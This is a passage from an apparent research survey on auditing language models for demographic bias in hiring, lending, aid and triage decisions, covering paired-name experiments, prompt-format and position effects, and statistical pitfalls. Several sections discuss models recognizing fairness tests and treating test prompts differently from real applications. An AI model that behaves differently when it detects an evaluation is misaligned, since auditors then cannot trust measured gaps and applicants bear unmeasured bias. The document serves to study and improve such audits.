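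Telling a model which values to hold doesn't reliably make its decisions match them either. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of values as a standing instruction. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and it consistently did so for the Claude models. Lekkerkerker (2026) tried 64 moral profiles on three small models in *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* and also found no dependable improvement.

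### Certifying values, decisions or both

Certifying values is attractive because the same model may screen job applicants, advise tenants and moderate posts, and a questionnaire costs far less than testing each use. The saving would be worthwhile if the scores predicted how the model treats people. Suppose that value scores and group gaps both follow bell curves across models. If the correlation between a good score and a small gap is 0.7, a model from the better-scoring half has a 75% chance of being in the half with smaller gaps. At a correlation of 0.3 the chance is 60%, and with no correlation it is 50%. If the correlation is negative, as Jung and colleagues found, buyers who rely on the certificate will tend to choose models with larger gaps.

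Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, doubt that better questionnaires would help. An agent is a model that can take actions, for example by using software tools. Its inputs and possible actions differ from those of a model answering a questionnaire. Questionnaires also rely on a model accurately reporting what it would do. Having the model reason first doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which used 4,941 scenarios, the gap between the values models stated and the dialogue they wrote persisted when they reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning.

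An auditor can give a model 10,000 job applications that differ only in the name, which nobody can do with a human recruiter. Auditors therefore have much less need than psychologists to use stated values as a proxy for behavior. This weakens one possible defense of value tests, that psychologists still find questionnaires useful even though people's stated values are also an imperfect guide to their behavior.

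When the possible harm is a decision about a person, the auditor should therefore certify decisions, which employment law also examines. This makes the certificate narrower, because a small gap in reference letters is weak evidence that the gap in housing recommendations is also small.

Requiring models to pass both tests adds protection only if the value test provides information that the decision test doesn't. If half of all models passed each test and the results were unrelated, requiring both would reject half of the models that pass the decision test, and the remaining models would treat groups no better than the rejected ones.

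Measuring values makes sense when the output is itself advice or opinion, because the possible harm is then a mismatch in priorities. The auditor should measure values in the kind of answer users receive, since short answers predict long ones poorly. For agents, *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) similarly scores what an agent does in tasks where values conflict. This score describes the agent's priorities, but to find a gap between groups, the auditor would still have to repeat the tasks with people from different groups.

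## Group gaps in experiments with paired applications

Economists tested employers for discrimination long before language models existed. They sent out invented job applications that differed in a signal of race or sex and counted the replies. Auditors now run the same kind of experiment on models. These audits are cheaper and more precise than the original experiments, but they usually test a hiring procedure that the researchers wrote themselves.

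### From employers to models

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and in each pair they gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those, such as Jerome, that were mostly Black names in the records but that many people in a street survey did not recognize as Black.

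Two identical résumés would have made an employer suspicious, so the résumés for each job differed. A random draw decided which résumé got which name. Over many advertisements the differences in quality cancel out, so only the names can explain any remaining gap. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 6.45/9.65, or 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule.

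The gap also depended on the quality of the résumés. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. An auditor who tested only weaker résumés would have found a gap of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for stronger ones.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,600 applications to 108 large companies, with up to four Black–white pairs per job. Companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.92, which passes. The racial gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. Averaging a model's results over many jobs or prompts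 could hide opposite gaps in the same way.

An auditor can give a model the same application twice and change only the name, so there are no differences in quality to average out. But Kline and colleagues tested each company's real hiring procedure, while a researcher who writes a prompt for a model learns how the model behaves under that prompt, which may not resemble any employer's.

### Conflicting results in 2023 and 2024

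The first experiments on models disagreed about which groups were disadvantaged. In 2023, Veldanda and colleagues detected no bias by race or sex in a few models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that the study's real résumés differed in education and experience, which made any effect of race hard to isolate.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several later studies. In one from 2024, models writing hiring emails favored white over Hispanic applicants, but acceptance rates varied across 820 prompt templates. Another found a preference for white women's names in hiring and salary recommendations. In a third, models that match résumés to jobs by comparing numerical representations of the text favored women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Yet when a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés, women scored higher and Black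 men lower. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes JobFair, a test of ten models in which seven were biased against men in at least one industry.

Keita and colleagues note that these studies used different candidates and measured different outputs, so their results may disagree because of the models or because of the study designs. To find out which, researchers would need to give many models the same applications and the same prompt.

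### Fourteen models and one prompt

Gao and colleagues ran an experiment with paired applications in June 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. A second test compared men and women in 48,048 pairs.

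Gao and colleagues prompted the model to act as an HR hiring manager and decide whether one candidate should advance to a phone interview. The prompt gave the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date, then the candidate's profile, but not the text of the advertisement. The model had to answer with one word, "yes" or "no". Gao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and, for the GPT-5 family, turned off hidden reasoning.

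The gaps below are in percentage points. A positive number means that white or male names did better.

| Model | Callback rate in the race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
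| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, is the only model in the group from before 2024 and the only one that significantly favored white or male names. Seven of the 13 newer models favored Black names by a margin that remained significant after correction for fourteen tests. In the second test, nine of the 12 newer models favored women by the same standard.

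The test of significance uses only the pairs in which the two profiles got different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo split 1,396 pairs, and the white name won 953 of them and the Black name 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 points. McNemar's test asks whether chance could produce such an uneven division:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts. The result is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Pairing also narrows the 95% interval to about 0.3 points on either side of the gap, compared with about 0.5 for two unrelated groups of the same size.

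In a test this large, even small gaps can be statistically significant. The largest gap is between men and women for Claude 3 Haiku. If its published callback rate of 25% is the average for both sexes, it advanced about 22.1% of men and 27.9% of women. The impact ratio is 22.1/27.9, or 0.79, so the model narrowly fails the four-fifths rule (a minimum of 0.80), with men at a disadvantage. This failure is uncertain, because sampling error alone puts the ratio between 0.78 and just above 0.80. Every other model passes for both sex and race. The lowest ratio for race is 0.93, for Llama 3.1 8B.

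The size of GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap also depends heavily on the choice of measure. In percentage points, the gap is about the same as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers. (Gao and colleagues call it larger, but they compare it with 1.6 points instead of Kline and colleagues' headline figure of 2.1.) Since the model advanced nearly everyone, its impact ratio is 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the employers. But it rejected about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with white names, so applicants with Black names were roughly a quarter more likely to be rejected.

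A model with a gap near zero may still respond to names. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers within 2,803 pairs (12%), but it favored white and Black names almost equally often. Nearly half of its callbacks went to a profile when it rejected the other one in the pair. Some of these differences may be noise, since identical calls can give different answers even at temperature 0. The model also advanced 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the test comparing men and women. Gao and colleagues say they kept the prompt constant and do not explain the difference, so this model's results deserve less weight.

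### How firm the reversal is

There is fairly good evidence that newer models tend to favor Black and female candidates in US hiring tests. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found the same pattern across 29 models, and a smaller penalty for disabled candidates than human employers impose. The evidence that older models did the opposite is weaker. In the fourteen-model audit, it comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, and the other early studies disagree.

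Both papers connect the reversal to alignment training. Gao and colleagues note that the models' race and gender gaps are positively correlated, and suggest that one mechanism shifted models towards both minority and female names. The correlation in their published figures is about 0.3 across 13 models but −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so there is no sign of a shared mechanism among the newer models.

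They also suggest that models have since moved towards neutrality. The racial gap in OpenAI's models fits this, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the group, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black names.

The reversal may not extend to other countries. In the 2026 Singapore experiment, résumés with Indian and Malay markers still tended to rank low, possibly because developers have worked mostly on the racial categories that matter in the United States.

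Models that favor women in hiring can still recommend higher pay for men. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models then estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male versions got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. As an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for men on average, although it called women back more often than men in the audit by Gao and colleagues. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found that some models were up to three times as likely to hire women as men but recommended paying women about 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for men.

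Names account for only part of the pay gap in the study by Keita and colleagues. The male versions of the résumés also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions contained words such as "empathetic". When both versions of 300 résumés otherwise had the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models given the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four given the role of a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

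### Where the prompt mentions the group

Gao and colleagues put the applicant's details in the user's message, after a system prompt with general instructions. An employer might arrange the prompt differently. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the position of demographic information matters by telling six commercial models, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, that the user belonged to one of 50 groups.

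The models first described all 50 groups to each kind of user, and a classifier scored the descriptions for negative sentiment from 0 to 1. For each group described, the measure of bias was the difference between the most and least negative description that any audience received. Placing the user's identity in the system prompt raised the average bias in five of the six models:

| Model | Average bias, system prompt minus user's message |
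|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.003 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.062 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |

In a second test, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as allocating organs for transplant. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, C, B, D and wrote in an imitation of African American speech. When the user's message gave the same identity, it ranked them A, B, C, D and wrote in standard English. Neumann and colleagues measured such changes with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so τ is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. In five of the six models, rankings differed more from those for an unidentified user when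 the system prompt gave the identity than when the user's message did.

The prompts differed in wording as well as position, however. The user's message contained only a statement such as "I am a Christian", while the system prompt named the group and also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction encourages a model to play to a stereotype and could account for much of the effect. The identity also belonged to the person asking, not to an applicant whom the model judges. The experiment gives auditors a reason to copy the employer's arrangement of the prompt exactly, but it doesn't estimate how much a hiring gap would change if they didn't.

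### The wording of the job advertisement

Many hiring prompts include the job advertisement. In a September study, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the advertisement's wording. Six small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters rated how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate on a scale from 1 to 10.

Twenty advertisements used assertive words such as "competitive", and twenty used cooperative ones such as "supportive". Women's scores averaged 6.72 for the assertive advertisements and 7.53 for the cooperative ones, while men's averaged 6.85 and 7.11. Men were therefore 0.13 points ahead for the assertive advertisements and 0.42 points behind for the cooperative ones. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that the change was significant for women but not for men, but showing that the two changes differ from each other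 would need a separate test. The jobs also differed, with titles such as Senior Sales Strategist in one set and Patient Care Coordinator in the other. The effect on women remained when the models received only the descriptions and disappeared when they received only the titles.

The test of race kept the job titles the same. One version of each advertisement used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other listed requirements like "seamless cultural fit", which earlier research on elite employers had linked to exclusion by race and class.

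| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |

White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger drops as a penalty for candidates who are not white. On average, the exclusionary language removed most of the other groups' advantage without putting them behind. The one exception was Mistral, which scored candidates who were not white 1.27 points below white candidates when the advertisement used that language.

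These effects are probably larger than they would be with real applications. The prompt stated the candidate's sex or race outright and gave no qualifications, so the model had little else to base a score on. The study reports average scores, not selection rates, so nobody can calculate an impact ratio from the published figures. Still, it shows a weakness in audits that use one advertisement or none. Audits should use the employer's real advertisements, including those for different kinds of work.

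### What the gap means

A well-run paired experiment shows that the signal caused the difference in treatment, because the two applications are otherwise identical and hidden differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. For an employer who uses the same model and prompt, this is direct evidence of how the model responds to names. The evidence applies only to that prompt, since asking the model to rank candidates instead of rating them can change the gap. It also does not apply to real applications if the model recognizes test applications and treats them differently.

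The size of the gap among real applicants is less clear. Most experiments use names that strongly suggest one group, but many members of that group have other names. For this reason, Bertrand and Mullainathan warn that their results do not represent the average African American. They also measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. Kline and colleagues add that an experiment can miss bias at later stages of hiring, or against applicants with qualifications it did not include. An impact ratio from invented applications is therefore not the ratio that an employer's own records would show.

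Names can also signal social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with data on the education of mothers who chose each name. About 77% of the mothers of girls called Aisha had finished high school, compared with 31% for Latonya. Yet résumés with the name Aisha got callbacks 2.2% of the time, compared with 9.1% for Latonya. Within each group of the same race and sex, names from better-educated families did not get more callbacks, although there were too few résumés per name for a firm conclusion. Kline and colleagues, with far more applications, also found no significant differences between first names within these groups.

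These checks concern employers, who may know little about the people who use a given name. A model has learned from far more text than an employer has read, and could associate names with income, education or citizenship. Auditors can easily repeat the check on a model by testing many names per group and publishing results for each name, whereas Gao and colleagues published only group averages.

The opposite problem occurs when the model doesn't detect a signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind each résumé, which also listed affiliations and sometimes a language. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but 48% of the time for Native American versions and 8% for white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. If an audit finds no gap for Native American applicants, the model may not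 have detected the signal.

The most important limit of paired experiments is that they can miss disparate impact. Suppose a model ignores names but rejects everyone with a long gap in employment and advances half of the rest. If 30% of one group and 10% of another have such a gap, the model advances 35% of the first group and 45% of the second. The impact ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. A paired experiment would find no difference, because both files in every pair have the same employment history.

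Taking names off applications does not solve this either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine open-weight models could still infer applicants' identity from the prose of résumés without names. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tested a related remedy on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as selection. Barach changed the sex, race and age of people in disadvantaged groups to those of the advantaged group, scored them again and corrected the decisions that changed. The impact ratio rose substantially but did not reach parity, because supposedly neutral features such as education and working hours also differ between groups. The scoring system was not a language model, but any system that weighs such features has the same problem. To find this kind of disparity,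 an auditor needs the selection rates of real applicants, or at least files that differ between groups as real ones do.

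## Experiments that vary the audit itself

Paired experiments have produced conflicting results about which groups models favor, but they also differ in their models, applications and ways of asking the question. To find out how much the way of asking matters, some researchers keep the models and applications the same and vary only the audit.

### Rating, ranking and dividing charitable aid

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the requests by hand after analyzing about 1.3 million GoFundMe appeals, and signaled race and sex only through names. The models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

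When rating, the models gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When ranking, they put Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind white claimants and Hispanic claimants 0.044 positions behind, though the 95% interval for Hispanic claimants just includes zero. Black claimants lost their advantage, with no detectable difference from white claimants. The direction therefore clearly reversed only for Asian claimants. The effects are small. A penalty of 0.067 positions amounts to dropping one place in about one ranking out of 15.

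Lukk also varied how obvious the test was. In a *transparent* bundle, the requests differ only in the names. In a *disguised* bundle they tell different stories as well, so the prompt looks less like an audit. To separate the effect of a name from the effect of a story, Lukk rotated both:

| Bundle | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
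| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Across the four bundles, each race appears once with every story and once in every position. Any remaining difference between the averages comes from the names or from chance.

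When dividing money among people of different races, the median model gave everyone the same amount in 100% of transparent bundles but only 2% of disguised ones. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that tests with otherwise identical applications understate the disparities that models produce under more realistic prompts.

The dollar figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, so random variation adds to the result instead of canceling out. A model that always splits equally has no random variation, but awards in disguised bundles vary from story to story. If they varied with a standard deviation of $800 for reasons unrelated to race, the means of two groups of 120 awards would differ by about $80 on average by chance. Some of the increase from $36 to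 $121 may therefore have nothing to do with race.

The reason for a person's need affected the amount they received far more than their name did. On average, models gave people who had made a bad choice, such as quitting a job, $469 less than people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, and $691 more than people with a stigmatized problem, such as heavy drinking. Like other paired experiments, the comparison of names cannot detect any disparate impact of this value orientation, because every group had the same mix of reasons.

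### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage from a public benchmark, *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), and gave the profiles the same 40 names that Lukk used. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in sets of four with ties allowed. Including the additional checks, they made 40,726 requests to the models.

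Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose one primary test, so that they could not later pick the most striking of many comparisons. They tested whether the gap between Black and white names in hiring reverses between rating and ranking, and found no reversal. The estimated change between formats was 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval, from −0.15 to 0.17, is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one in the aid study.

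Vohra and Ravikiran had also planned 36 comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian names each against white names, and women's names against men's). With 36 tests at the 5% level, chance would produce about two significant results. They therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. None of the 36 comparisons remained significant after the correction.

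Some of them came fairly close. Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white ones in hiring (interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The lending result has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.002, but the smallest of 36 p-values has to be below about 0.0014 to count as significant, unless others are nearly as small. Both gaps are in the same direction as the one in the aid study and about half its size, so a slight advantage in ratings may well be real. It hardly affected decisions. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white names, an impact ratio of more than 0.99.

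The first 150 hiring bundles left the ranking results too uncertain, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 more. They then ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a gap is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. The limit was 0.067 positions, Lukk's figure for Asian claimants, and the combined data ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052. The study could reliably detect only penalties of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either.

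Even in hiring, the bound covers only the comparison between Black and white names. Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, and Vohra and Ravikiran give no comparable bound for Asian names. Their experiment is good evidence that Black applicants do not face a ranking penalty of that size under these prompts, but it hardly tests the clearest reversal in the original study.

The aid requests may explain part of the difference between the two studies. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's requests on their own five models, they found a ranking penalty of 0.064 positions for Asian claimants and a rating advantage of 0.193 points for Black claimants. Both effects are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero.

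Vohra and Ravikiran also suggest that the ban on ties in Lukk's ranking prompt may have contributed. Forced choice did produce a large gap in the Sydney résumé experiment by Chen and Xiao. It is a less convincing explanation here, because the models in the newer study were allowed to declare ties but declared none in the disguised bundles. A ban on ties should also matter most when the requests are identical, yet in Lukk's data the penalty for Asian claimants was larger in disguised bundles (0.075 positions) than in transparent ones (0.050).

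A change of format can also leave a gap in place but change which group fares worst. In the Singapore hiring experiment by Tan and colleagues, Indian and Malay candidates ranked low both when models compared candidates head to head and when they scored résumés and drew up a shortlist. Indian candidates came last in the first format, and Malay women came last in the second. Keita and colleagues varied the analysis instead and found that models' higher pay estimates for men persisted under 48 different specifications.

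### Planted disparities and placebo groups

A study that finds no gap needs to show that it could have found one. For this purpose, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
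| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger disparities, but the intervals for the smaller ones include zero. Since the dispute is about a penalty of 0.067 positions, the equivalence test is the stronger evidence. Planting a disparity in the rankings also tests only the statistics, so it cannot show whether the models detected what the names signaled. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure that.

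A *placebo group* guards against the opposite error of finding a gap where none exists. Vohra and Ravikiran built disguised bundles in which all four names signaled the same race and sex, then divided the candidates into made-up groups. Any difference between these groups must come from chance or a flaw in the design, so it shows how large a gap the method can produce without any demographic contrast.

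Auditors can easily choose the wrong baseline for noise. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as a substantial disparity. But when six numbers come from the same bell curve, the average gap between the highest and lowest is 2.25 times the average gap between two numbers from that curve, so almost the entire result was an artifact. After correcting the comparison, they still found a consistent order of groups in four of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt. All four were in hiring, and names of white men scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group.

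A similar problem affects the *flip rate*, which is how often a decision changes when only the person's group changes. In *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a clinical agent received the same invented patients ten times, with nothing changed. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was lowest for transfers to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for caution about controlled drugs (17.9%). An auditor who changed the patient's race and saw 8.7% of decisions flip would therefore have no evidence of bias.

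A flip rate no higher than this floor is not evidence of fairness either. If a model approves an application with probability p₁ under one group's name and p₂ under another's, the expected flip rate is

½(f₁ + f₂) + (p₁ − p₂)²

where f = 2p(1 − p) is the flip rate between identical runs. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40. The floors are then 0.50 and 0.48, with an average of 0.49, and the group gap adds only 0.01. The impact ratio is 0.80, yet the flip rate barely moves. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the direction of the flips, as McNemar's test does, instead of counting them.

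### Wording and position

To test the effect of wording, Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of the hiring experiment with two paraphrases of the instructions. Under one of them, Black names seemed to fall 0.32 standard deviations behind white names, the opposite of the original result. The cause was how names were assigned to applications, not the paraphrase. This smaller test did not combine every application with every name, and the assignment schedule repeatedly paired the same names with the same applications.

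As a result, Black names were assigned to weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for those assigned white names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications, the paraphrases hardly changed the racial gap, and a new sample with balanced names confirmed this. Paired experiments are meant to prevent unequal applications, but a subset of a balanced experiment is not necessarily balanced.

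Candidates gained 0.11 rank positions from being listed first, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The interval for the difference between these two effects is −0.167 to 0.057, so the data do not establish that position matters more than demographics. The title *The Audit Decides the Verdict* therefore goes further than the data support. In the main experiment, no group gap survived correction in any of the three formats, so the verdict did not depend on the format.

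Position effects can be much larger. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models pick the better of two summaries, then pick again with the order swapped. When the models were not allowed to declare a tie, they chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of cases, which means they picked a different summary the second time.

In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested 12 models, most of them designed or tuned to return a choice rather than text, on questions about social stereotypes. Swapping the first two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of the answers, depending on the model and topic, while repeating the test without the swap changed only about 0.5%. Position probably matters most when a model has little other basis for choosing. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised bundles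 contained candidates of clearly different quality, while many of the stereotype questions are designed to give no basis for choosing either person.

An auditor can cancel out a position effect by rotating the candidates, but an employer usually lists them in a single order. If that order is alphabetical, and surnames from one group tend to come late in the alphabet, a preference for early candidates puts that group at a disadvantage that an audit with rotated lists would miss.

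### What a recognized test can show

A model may recognize that a prompt is a fairness test and respond more carefully than it would to a real application. Suppose it recognizes a share r of the test prompts, and that the group gap is g₁ when it recognizes the test and g₂ when it doesn't. The audit then measures

r × g₁ + (1 − r) × g₂

Real applicants experience g₂. If the model recognizes every test prompt, r is 1 and g₂ drops out of the formula. More prompts of the same kind would make the estimate of g₁ more precise but would not help estimate g₂, which could be larger than g₁, smaller or the same.

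Transparent bundles come close to this extreme. Vohra and Ravikiran's models gave equal ranks in every bundle in which identical applications carried names of different races. They also gave equal ranks in every bundle in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The ties between races therefore may not show that the models were hiding their preferences, even though the models always chose a fairness test when asked to pick the purpose of the request from a list.

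Lukk had argued that equal splitting was specific to race and sex, because models rarely split the money equally when only the reason for needing it differed. But that reason can affect who should get help. The hobby is a better control because it is irrelevant to a loan, and the result suggests that models treat candidates equally whenever the difference between them is irrelevant, which would be correct behavior. Vohra and Ravikiran cannot confirm this, because the models called the hobby bundles fairness tests as often as they did the racial ones.

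A model can also treat groups equally in its final answers while its probabilities lean towards a stereotype. Jev, a commercial model in the study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, gives a probability for each option. On questions without enough information to choose a person, it declined to choose 99.5% of the time. On one question about who spoke proper English, it gave a probability of 0.64 to declining, 0.36 to a judge and 0 to a line cook. Across all 11 categories of questions, the probability it gave to named people leaned towards the stereotype. An auditor who can see these probabilities can learn from a transparent test even if every final answer is neutral.

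The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values shape their answers, measured bias fell greatly in almost all models when each prompt began with a note saying that it was part of an evaluation. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025), six older open-weight models used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt mentioned gender or resembled a test question. Those prompts also changed the task, for example by asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a word, so the shift may not have come from recognizing a test. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

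Artificial prompts can mislead auditors for other reasons. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the hiring prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favoring Black and female candidates.

### How often models recognize a test

Estimates of recognition depend heavily on how the researcher asks. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked about its purpose, either with five options, one of which was a test of fairness or demographic bias, or as an open question. The table gives the share of answers that identified a fairness test:

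| Candidates in the bundle | Five options | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, placebo groups | 74% | 5% |

When given a list of options, the models identified 70% of the disguised racial bundles as fairness tests, but they said the same of 74% of the placebo bundles, which contained no demographic contrast. The list apparently led them to that answer. The open question probably gives too low a figure, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The replies to it were also scored with a keyword rule that nobody had independently validated. With options, Qwen3.5 identified only 33% of the disguised racial bundles as fairness tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 identified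 all of them.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records came from a test or from real use. Questions chosen for one model sometimes did little better than chance with another, so the researchers selected the most effective combination for each model from 20 versions of the question. The resulting AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The answers also depended on which model had written the conversations, and in one comparison every model found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

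These figures measure whether a model can identify a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility while judging an applicant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six open-weight models it examined distinguish tests from real use in some layers, regardless of the models' answers about it. An auditor who can reach a model only through its provider's interface cannot examine those states. But the auditor can place invented applications among an employer's real ones, as economists did to study employers, so that both reach the model with the same prompt.

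## Repeated audits of models in service

A *served model* is one that its provider runs and can change, and that others access only by name. Most employers who use a commercial model use a served model. New York City lets them rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for a year, which makes sense only if the model behind the name stays much the same for that long. Running the same audit again later checks this directly.

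Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran repeated audits using a task from venture capital. The prompt described a start-up with an AI language-learning tool and asked whether to invest and how many euros. The founders differed only in name (with matching pronouns) and university. The 36 names covered two genders and six origins, with three names for each combination. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua served as elite universities, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology as ordinary ones. Each model judged all 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

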